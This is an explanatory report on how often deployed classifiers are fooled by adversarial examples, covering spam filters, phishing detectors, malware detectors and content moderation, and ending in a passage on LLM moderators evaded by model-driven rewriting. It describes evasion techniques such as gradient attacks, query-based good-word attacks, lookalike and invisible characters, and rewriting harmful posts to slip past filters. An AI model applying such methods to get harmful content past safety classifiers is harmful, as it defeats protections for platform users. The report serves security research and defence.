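# How often deployed classifiers can be fooled by adversarial examples, and whether larger models resist them better

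## What is an adversarial example, and how is a classifier's weakness to one measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, while the right answer stays the same. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and they can do very well on ordinary inputs but still fail on inputs chosen to defeat them.

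Attackers use adversarial examples against a classifier that is already deployed. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, call this evasion. They distinguish it from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, and from inversion, where the attacker tries to copy the model or recover its training data. This report covers only evasion.

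The first cases came from spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalized for every feature of a message they change, and named fraud detection among the fields with the same problem. Soon afterwards, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek counted how many innocent words a spammer has to add to get a message through. Those filters were linear, meaning that they added up evidence. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; conference version 2013) showed that a search following the slope of the classifier's score also defeated non-linear models, including neural networks, although the idea had spread that more complicated classifiers would hold up better.

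Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness while studying what image networks had learned, and gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, the team expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then offered a simple explanation and an attack that needs very little computation. Many later papers date the field from about this time, which Biggio and Roli think is ten years too late.

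### A score, a threshold and a limit on change

Most classifiers compute a score and then use it to choose a label. In the two spam filters that Lowd and Meek studied, every word has a weight, positive if it appears more in spam and negative if it appears more in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold. Lowd and Meek trained the filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which left just under 290,000 features. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On that scale, adding any set of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam past the filter, and the feature with the most negative weight in one of the filters had a weight of −0.63.

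A neural network takes more steps to compute its score, and when there are many classes it computes a score for each and picks the highest. The attacker always has to shift the scores enough to change the classifier's decision without spoiling the input.

To state this exactly, write *f* for the classifier, *x* for the original input and *y* for its true label. Following Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an altered input *x′* is an adversarial example if

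- D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between two inputs;
- the true label of *x′* is still *y*;
- *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Image researchers usually don't check case by case that the true label stays the same. They set ε small and assume that so small a change cannot turn a cat into a dog. Papers differ on whether the classifier must have labeled *x* correctly before the change; here it must, since otherwise there is nothing to attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In security work, attackers usually benefit only when malware is classified as harmless, not when a harmless program is flagged as malware.

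Most work on images uses one of two distances. The maximum-change distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the input. The Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.02 gives a maximum change of 0.02 and a Euclidean distance of 2. Changing 16 pixels by 0.5 also gives a Euclidean distance of 2, but a maximum change of 0.5. A small maximum-change limit therefore lets every pixel change slightly but rules out a large change to any of them. A common maximum-change limit for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness.

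Text can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.02, and changing one letter can change a sentence's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". Limits on text therefore count edited characters or words. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest capping the number of words changed so that the message keeps its meaning. Tabular data, such as payment records, is difficult for a different reason, because the columns have different units and the attacker controls only some of them. A card thief chooses the amount and the shop but not the account's age. With PDF files, an attacker can add content to a malicious file but cannot safely remove any, so many of the counts a detector relies on can only go up.

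Dalvi and colleagues measure changes to features by their cost to the adversary instead of by distance. The adversary makes the changes only if their total cost is less than the gain from evading the classifier. This seems a more natural limit for fraud, but someone has to estimate the costs, and Dalvi and colleagues concede that in practice each side could only guess at the other's.

### Why resistance to noise tells so little

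Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs and blocks anything that scores above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.02. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.02 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.02 to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.

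If the signs are chosen at random, each input still moves the score by 0.0002, but about half push it up and half push it down, so the changes nearly cancel. The typical shift (the standard deviation) is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. An attacker who chooses every sign can shift the score by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2, which is more than enough to change the classification of an input with a score of 1. Random signs would have to produce a shift fifty standard deviations from the average to change it, which will not happen in any test anyone could run.

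Goodfellow and colleagues show that the chosen perturbation shifts the score by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of inputs, *m* is the average size of a weight and ε is the most any one input may change. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each input stays the same. It is about √*n* times the shift from random signs, here a factor of 100. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result for Euclidean distance. To change the label, random noise has to be about √*n* times as large as the smallest chosen perturbation that does so. Their proof covers linear classifiers, and also non-linear ones if the boundary between the classes curves only gently. They also showed that an attacker confined to a random one per cent of the possible directions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum, which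 may still be too small to notice.

Real networks also withstand random noise better than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits until a small network got every one wrong, which took an average distortion of 0.058. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

The linear example does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable, though. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that they are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found more bends in the network's response along the attack direction than along a random one. This result contradicts the claim that the network is nearly linear, but many small changes that push the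 output in the same direction can still add up to a large one.

Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may still find it.

"Robustness" can refer to at least four kinds of altered input, so it matters which kind a tester used. Random noise and typos, such as static on a line or a slipped key, are unintentional. The tester draws them by chance and reports an average. Natural corruptions, such as fog, motion blur or a poor scan, are also unintentional, but they follow patterns and can be large. With small optimised perturbations, somebody searches for the change that does the most damage within a fixed limit on its size. Unrestricted rewriting has no such limit, so the attacker may produce anything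 that still serves the purpose. The same text can fall into more than one category: "Vi@gra" might be a typing error, but it is an attack when a spammer picks it because the filter does not recognise it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complain that papers on defence mostly study small perturbations, though few real attackers have any reason to limit themselves to these. Their best example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a copyright detector. The pirate crops the picture or films a television screen. Viewers can see the difference but don't mind, because they want the pirate to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues grade attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted must make a change that no human could detect. Others may visibly alter a given input as long as they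 preserve its content, or create a new input that carries the required content or merely looks genuine. The least restricted may submit any input.

Carlini and colleagues accept that testing only small perturbations is narrow, but they defend it because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. By this argument, passing the test is much less informative than failing it, since a model that withstands small changes may still be fooled by such an attacker.

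### How attackers search

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a tiny change to each input. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, and the best attack under a maximum-change limit is the one worked out above. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the same method to a neural network in a single step, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the model's error. On handwritten digits with ε at 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple linear-style classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. Stronger versions take many small steps because the network's gradient changes as the input moves. If a step takes the input past the limit, they move it back within the limit.

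An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters can learn from its answers. If the system returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and seeing how the score changes. The search is slower if the system returns only a label, but Lowd and Meek showed that it still works on their spam filters. They changed a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the label flipped, which gave them a message that was only just spam. They then added dictionary words to it one at a time, and counted any word that flipped the label back as a "good word". Adding 30 of the best words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who couldn't send queries, and had to guess good words from public collections of text, needed up to 150. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be caught, because so many spammers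 had already padded their messages with such words that they had become a sign of spam.

A third route is transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model, if possible on labels obtained from the target, uses the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples, and sends those to the target. When Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial images of digits between six models, the receiving model misclassified from 2% to 87% of them, depending on the pair.

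A white-box attack has full access to the model's parameters, while a black-box attack can only send inputs and see outputs. Either kind is adaptive if it was designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. A white-box attack reused without changes may therefore not be adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker should start once the defence is complete, and start again if the defender changes it.

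The choice of attack can decide the result. Biggio and Roli recall that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector for malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of malicious files past it. They attributed this to the detector's non-linear form. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and after Biggio's group published a gradient attack for non-linear ones, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that detectors of this type were vulnerable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which had been published with their inventors' own attempts at adaptive testing. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Often a defence only obscures the gradient that a standard attack follows, so the attack fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

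Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs with their correct labels, is the defence that has lasted best. In the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise left it between 86% and 90%. Adversarial training takes more computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that is practical, provable and scalable.

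### Two ways to count

Attack success rate is the share of a classifier's correct answers that become wrong under attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. The denominators differ, and invented figures for two classifiers show how much that can matter.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right before the attack | 900 | 700 |
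| Of those, wrong after it | 360 | 210 |
| Still right | 540 | 490 |
| **Attack success rate** | 360 / 900 = 40% | 210 / 700 = 30% |
| **Robust accuracy** | 540 / 1,000 = 54% | 490 / 1,000 = 49% |

B looks stronger than A by attack success rate but weaker by robust accuracy, and both figures are correct. B makes so many mistakes without an attack that the attacker has fewer correct answers to change. As long as the attack doesn't correct any mistakes, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For A, this is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

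*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives both formulas. It divides successful targeted attacks by all test inputs, so its targeted and untargeted success rates have different denominators. Lowd and Meek found that adding thirty words got half of the blocked spam past the filter. That is an attack success rate of 50%, and it excludes legitimate mail and spam that was already getting through. All of these rates are per input, and a system that lets an attacker keep trying can fail far more often than they suggest.

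Either number also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Suppose one attack fools 200 of the 900 inputs that classifier A gets right, and a second attack fools 160 others. The attacks succeed 22% and 18% of the time separately, but an attacker who can use both succeeds 40% of the time, which is the figure a defender needs. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduces a standard test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an input as lost if any of them succeeds. When AutoAttack was applied to more than 50 models from 35 published defences, some had lower robust accuracy than their inventors had reported. Since no attack is sure to find every weakness, measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit on the true value, and measured attack success rate as a lower limit.

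The budget matters as much. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models and found that the ranking of two defences could reverse when they changed ε or gave the attack more steps. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against budget, and against the number of steps or queries, instead of reporting a single point. Published results often omit these curves, and according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), tests of the attacks themselves often have flaws serious enough to make the resulting robustness claims unreliable.

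Attacks on language models have no agreed budget ε that separates a fair attempt from an unfair one. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer can rephrase the request, translate it or spread it over several messages. *Position* (2025), whose subtitle says that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, notes that the field had moved slowly even on small image perturbations, where everyone could agree on what counted as a success. It argues that the newer problems are harder to define and solve, and harder still to evaluate.

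## What is known about attacks on classifiers in real use?

Nobody has measured how often attackers fool the classifiers that companies run. Researchers have published a few case studies, surveys and incident databases, but these count different things. A prevalence figure could be the share of systems with any weakness, the share of inputs that an attacker could flip into the wrong class, the share of attempts that succeed, or the resulting losses.

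An invented example shows how much these figures can differ. A company screens a million web pages a month for phishing pages, which are fake login pages that steal passwords. Its own testers, who have the model's parameters, alter 1,000 phishing pages that the classifier normally catches and get 600 of them through. Real phishers submit 2,000 altered pages during the month and get 20 through, and two of those 20 each collect one person's password. The company can truthfully say that all of its systems have a weakness, since it has only one system, that attackers can get 60% of the phishing pages it normally catches past it, that 1% of real attempts succeed, that one in 50,000 of the pages it screens is a successful attack, or that two people had their passwords stolen.

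An attacker with a low success rate per attempt can also still get through by trying many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. A fixed classifier gives the same page the same result every time, so resubmitting an unchanged page doesn't help. An attacker who adjusts the page after each result may need far fewer than 300 attempts.

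Rare attacks are also hard to find by auditing. Raff and colleagues advise companies to audit a random sample of their classifier's decisions, because this puts an upper limit on the share that could be attacks. But if attacks made up 1% of all decisions, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time. In the invented company, where one page in 50,000 is a successful attack, auditors would have to examine about 150,000 pages for a 95% chance of seeing one, and they would then have to recognise it as an attack.

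### Evidence from inside deployed systems

The nearest thing to a count of attacks in real use comes from a commercial phishing detector. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined the logs of a cybersecurity company whose detector combines several image classifiers for tasks such as matching logos and spotting login forms. The detector sends a page to human analysts when its classification is uncertain.

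In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two members of the team looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. They had viewed 4,600 pages by then, so about 2% qualified. The rest were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had changed its logo.

The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, often several at once. Of these pages, 25 had a restyled company name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the company's name. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, but they acknowledge that only the attackers know for sure.

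The 2% is a share of only the pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It excludes phishing pages that the detector confidently blocked, as well as those it confidently passed as harmless. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often phishers succeed, though it is good evidence of how they try to evade a detector.

Phishers may have little reason to do anything cleverer, because the classifier is often only one of several obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers. The system looks for signs of automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally uses a classifier to judge the content. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This undermines the black-box attacks that researchers usually study,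 which need many queries and a clear answer to each.

Skilled attackers do well once those obstacles are gone. In a 2021 contest, the organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and let them query seven detectors as often as they liked, returning the detector's score each time. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries, and the fourth-placed team used 9,982. The winners submitted their last entry on day 42, but a lone contestant who used 608 queries had finished by day 12. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how hard an attack is, but in this contest it was a poor guide to the human effort.

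In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues at Microsoft attacked their own organisation's deployed products, which had millions of users. They had even better access, because they knew the code, the model parameters and the configuration, yet they seldom succeeded at the first attempt. They give no success rate and don't name the products.

Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that joined several models together. If a model meant to reject invalid inputs fails to do so, the next model has to judge something far outside its training data, and an attacker can exploit the result. Making each model more accurate doesn't fix this. Attacks with physical objects were unstable on video, working in some frames and failing in others. But weaknesses could go unfixed for a long time, because engineers had to keep old models running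 until the new ones had processed enough data.

Evtimov and colleagues recommend cutting users off after several bad inputs. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a limit of ten attempts would reduce an attacker's overall chance from 95% to just under 10%, provided the attacker can't open another account.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is the usual source of cases from outside the laboratory. Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from it and added some from well-known papers on attacks claimed to be practical. They dropped cases with no independent details and those that needed only human effort, which left eight. For each, they asked whether the attacker had an easier route to the same goal, whether the attack would serve any real goal, and whether ordinary security measures would have stopped it. They also noted whether academics had staged the attack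 and whether the person who found the weakness had reported it to the owner.

Judging by their descriptions, five of the eight cases involve evasion, and researchers carried out four of those five. One team took apart an antivirus product made by Cylance and found a list of trusted programs that the company used to prevent false alarms. When the team added text from those programs to malicious files, the product passed the files as harmless. Raff and colleagues point out that this repeated the old good-word attack on spam filters. Another team copied a spam filter made by Proofpoint and used the copy to get messages past the original, but left other parts of the company's detection system untouched. The researchers' other two attacks used a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition and a sound played to fool a voice check.

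In the fifth case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Fooling the classifier caused a real loss, but the criminals forged a moving face instead of making a small change to an existing image. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the loss.

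Eight cases from a catalogue of published attacks show that outsiders have evaded commercial products. The cases aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many attacks failed or how many systems were never attacked.

### What practitioners report

Survey results can be given as proportions, but usually of people or organisations, and the questions are often about what worries them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Ten said poisoning was the attack on machine learning that would hurt them most, and two said adversarial examples. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

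Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but when asked what had happened, only five of them described attacks on machine learning, two of which were poisoning. Of the other 19, nine gave too little detail to interpret, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary computer crime such as botnets.

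That leaves three reports of evasion, about 2% of the sample. Two were about recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third was about job seekers who used spam to work out the best strategy.

Even so, three may be too low a count, because it leaves out an attempt at evasion that one participant mentioned when answering a later question about an attack on the privacy of training data. Users had tried different comments to see which ones set off the spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned.

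In a later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 practitioners in 2023 what access outsiders had to their AI systems. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which a white-box attack requires. Roughly another 34.6% reported enough access for a black-box attack. These are shares of systems that someone could try to attack. The researchers did not test whether an attack would work, and the answers cover only the routes that practitioners knew about.

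Respondents tended to set either a low query limit or none. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries and about as many set no limit, while only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that many published black-box attacks need. Even with a limit near 100, an attacker whose attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Few people seem to be looking for attacks. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. None monitored their models for adversarial attacks, almost none had tested for them before release, and nearly half had never heard of the subject. Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing platform and don't generalise from such a small group. Many participants worked on tasks such as sales forecasting, where an outsider has little to gain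 from a wrong answer. The one participant who worked in defence intelligence said his team saw such attacks all the time.

### Where the familiar percentages come from

Articles about attacks on AI often cite a figure of 30%. Apruzzese and colleagues trace it to a 2020 prediction by the research company Gartner that by 2022 about 30% of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Hiter (2021), in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, also reported it as a forecast about all cyberattacks. Dash (2023), in *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?*, a blog post from a company that sells AI security, gives it as 30% of "AI cyberattacks" and omits the date. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* does the same.

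The two versions differ greatly in scale, since 30% of all cyberattacks would be an enormous number, while 30% of attacks on AI could be a handful. Both are forecasts for 2022, not measurements, and neither gives a separate figure for adversarial examples. When the date is omitted, readers may mistake the forecast for a statement about the present.

VentureBeat also repeats a Gartner finding that 41% of organisations had experienced some kind of AI security incident. Unlike the previous figure, this one comes from a survey. According to the article, 60% of the incidents involved insiders compromising data and 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. If each affected organisation had one incident, about 11% of all organisations would have suffered such an attack. The article doesn't report how many of those attacks used adversarial examples.

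Dash's post also states that 25 out of 28 organisations struggle to find the right tools to secure their machine learning. The figure comes from the introduction to an interview study by Siva Kumar and colleagues. Their findings give 22 out of 25 instead, because three government organisations did not answer satisfactorily. The larger figure seems to count those three as lacking tools. Both figures measure how prepared organisations felt, not how often they were attacked.

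More recent numbers also don't show how many attacks were attempted or how many worked, because they are shares of organisations that noticed at least one attack. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. In the previous 12 months, 29% had seen an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications, and 32% had seen an attack that used an application's prompt. Prompt attacks mostly target models that write text, although some may also have to get past a safety filter.

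### What goes unrecorded

Incident databases do not settle the question. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) lists nine, which ranged from 31 entries to more than 16,600 as of July 2026. Most draw on news stories, and many mix attacks with ethical failures that involved no attacker. The largest, run by the OECD, includes both.

Bieringer and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which an AI security incident must lead to harm, such as injury, property damage or a breach of people's rights. This is sensible for a register of incidents, but it excludes evasions that cause no such harm, however easy they were.

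*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with new ones in a collection of 32 incidents. Of the collections the paper lists, it is the only one that draws on anonymous reports, which should make it easier for companies to admit to problems. Many of the incidents happened because somebody neglected standard security or privacy practice.

Published success rates probably overestimate how often attacks succeed against the average system. Red teams have limited time and spend it on targets that look promising. Researchers who break a well-known product can publish the result, but often have no paper if they fail. Apruzzese and colleagues specifically praise papers that report failed attacks by weak adversaries. The choice of subject also distorts the evidence. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese's team found at four leading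 security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used image data and only 20% experimented on real systems.

Counts of real attacks, by contrast, are probably too low. A company has little to gain from disclosing that its filter failed, and the details could help the next attacker. A successful evasion may also go unnoticed, because the classifier has recorded the input as harmless. Even when somebody spots the mistake, it can be hard to tell whether an attacker caused it, as the two reports about autonomous vehicles show.

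Selective testing inflates the share of attempts that succeed, while secrecy and missed attacks reduce the number of recorded incidents. These biases don't cancel out because they affect different measures. A high red-team success rate and a nearly empty incident database can both be accurate for the same system.

### Does it matter in practice?

People who consider adversarial examples a minor risk mostly point to the effort an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that computing the adversarial change takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. Since plenty of simpler attacks already get past detectors, he asked why a company should make defending against this one its priority.

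Raff and colleagues make a similar argument about hospitals, where somebody with enough access to alter a medical scan unnoticed could more easily alter the patient's record. They also cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full access. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that attacks in academic papers often ignore operating conditions and may fail outside the laboratory.

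Mink and colleagues argue that there may be more attacks than reported, because attacks are hard to detect and companies have only recently begun to audit their models. They also note that many researchers have evaded production systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists manipulated inputs among the incidents that still have no clear path to detection or attribution. A 33% success rate also does little to stop an attacker who can try again, since at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 87% of the time.

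Some of the evidence that attacks are a serious threat is not specifically about adversarial examples. Alina Oprea, a co-author of a report from NIST, the US standards institute, said that most of the attacks it covers are fairly easy to mount. But the report covers several kinds of attack, and her example was poisoning. Mink and colleagues name three real attacks to show that the threat is serious, and two of them are also poisoning.

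A sceptic can also point out that Apruzzese and colleagues checked the logs of a real detector and found blurred logos. This is fair evidence about the pages the detector was unsure of, but it doesn't cover the pages the detector confidently passed.

Part of the disagreement is about the definition of an adversarial example. The sceptics have the better case if the term covers only inputs built by following gradients, since none of these studies documents a criminal who used one. But if it also covers blurred logos, phishers routinely produce adversarial examples, and hardly anyone counts how many.

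Whether a robust classifier is worth using depends on how much accuracy it loses as well as how common attacks are, as a simple model from Raff and colleagues shows. In the model, *A* is the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, *p* is the share of all inputs that are attacks, and *z* is the accuracy a company would give up to make the classifier robust. The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary classifier and that the robust one does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, the ordinary classifier's error rate is (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*, and the robust one's is 1 − *A* + *z*. These are equal when *z* = *Ap*. If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust classifier is worth using only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%.

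That is a demanding condition, and it leaves out the computation needed for training, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust classifier remains worthwhile until the company gives up almost 48 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts.

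Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies against building robust models for now, but make exceptions for governments, banks and firms whose models end up inside other companies' products. Antivirus makers are in a similar position, because anyone can buy the product and take it apart. Raff and colleagues also expect that as companies close the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest one left. The interviews and surveys by Siva Kumar, Mink, Grosse and their colleagues all date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't cover any such shift since then.

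## How often can content moderation classifiers be evaded?

Researchers have got from 1% to more than 99% of altered posts past moderation tools, depending on the test. The results vary because researchers attacked different parts of the system, allowed different changes to the posts and calculated the rate from different totals. Some tested live services that any platform can use, while others tested models they ran themselves. Nobody seems to have published a test of a platform's whole moderation system.

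A platform usually checks an upload in several stages. It compares images with a list of known forbidden images, and classifiers score the text and pictures. The platform may send a post to human reviewers if the classifier isn't confident either way, as *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes. It can still remove posts that get through if users report them later.

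Changing the input can defeat both the list and the classifiers. It works much less well against human reviewers, because the message has to stay readable for its audience, so reviewers can read it too. But reviewers see only the posts that a classifier is unsure about or somebody reports. So the sender does best with a post that the classifier confidently passes and the audience is happy to see, like the pirated boxing match.

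### Early tests on comments

Much of the early evidence concerns Perspective, a live Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting phrases from the service's demonstration page. They misspelled the insults or broke them up with dots and spaces, and the scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. They chose the changes by hand and could see the score after each try, so the results show that Perspective could be evaded but don't measure how often.

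A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested the same nine altered phrases and got scores between 38% and 94%. Google had evidently updated the model, but the update dealt better with the published examples than with the underlying weakness. When the researchers changed the word boundaries and added one friendly word, all nine phrases scored below 40%, the range that Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic.

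*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) states that Perspective has not improved significantly since 2017, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. But it studies negated insults such as "not an idiot", and a model could have improved on misspellings without improving on negation.

Gröndahl and colleagues also rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from published research and attacked them in the laboratory. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hate speech a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Under the same trick, the five classifiers that read whole words fell to 0.01 or less, because they treated the altered text as one unknown word. The two that read sequences of characters fell only from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Training on misspelled examples restored most of the performance lost to misspellings, but training on text with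 altered word boundaries barely helped the word-based classifiers when the spaces were missing.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) report the first usable rate for Perspective in *White-to-Black*. In a transfer attack, they altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled them toxic, then sent them to Perspective. With about five characters changed per comment, 42% lost the "toxic" label. But the average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.67, and a comment counted as a success if it reached the "uncertain" band between 0.3 and 0.7. A platform that sends uncertain comments to reviewers might still catch those.

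Gil and colleagues also checked whether the comments were still toxic after being altered, a step many studies omit. Human annotators rated 87.6% of a set of altered toxic sentences as toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

Some changes to text are invisible to the reader, because different character codes can look the same on screen or not appear at all. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used this to alter 250 toxic sentences, with at most five changes to each, and ran them through an open IBM classifier on their own machines. Lookalike letters and two kinds of control code cut its performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the software that splits the text into pieces discarded them. A test with 50 sentences showed that the live Perspective service was also vulnerable to this kind of attack.

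These attacks, unusually, have a fairly complete fix, which is to turn the text into an image and read it back with character recognition. In a test on a translation model, this stopped every attack except some of those using lookalike letters, but it lowered ordinary translation quality by 6.2%. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts that criminals were already using such tricks in 2018, when phishers hid invisible characters in web links to get them past the security checks in Microsoft's Office 365.

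### Language models as moderators

Many platforms now use large language models to classify posts. These models can handle odd spellings much better than the word-based classifiers of 2018, so attackers have more reason to rewrite the whole message.

The largest recent test is *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which uses 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. All of them had escaped moderation until users reported them. The posts covered pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that lures people off the platform. Language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as moderators. Another language model rewrote the posts over twelve rounds, learning from each round's results, and could change any number of characters. A rewrite counted as a success if it got past the moderator and the rewriting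 model judged that its harmful meaning was still recognisable.

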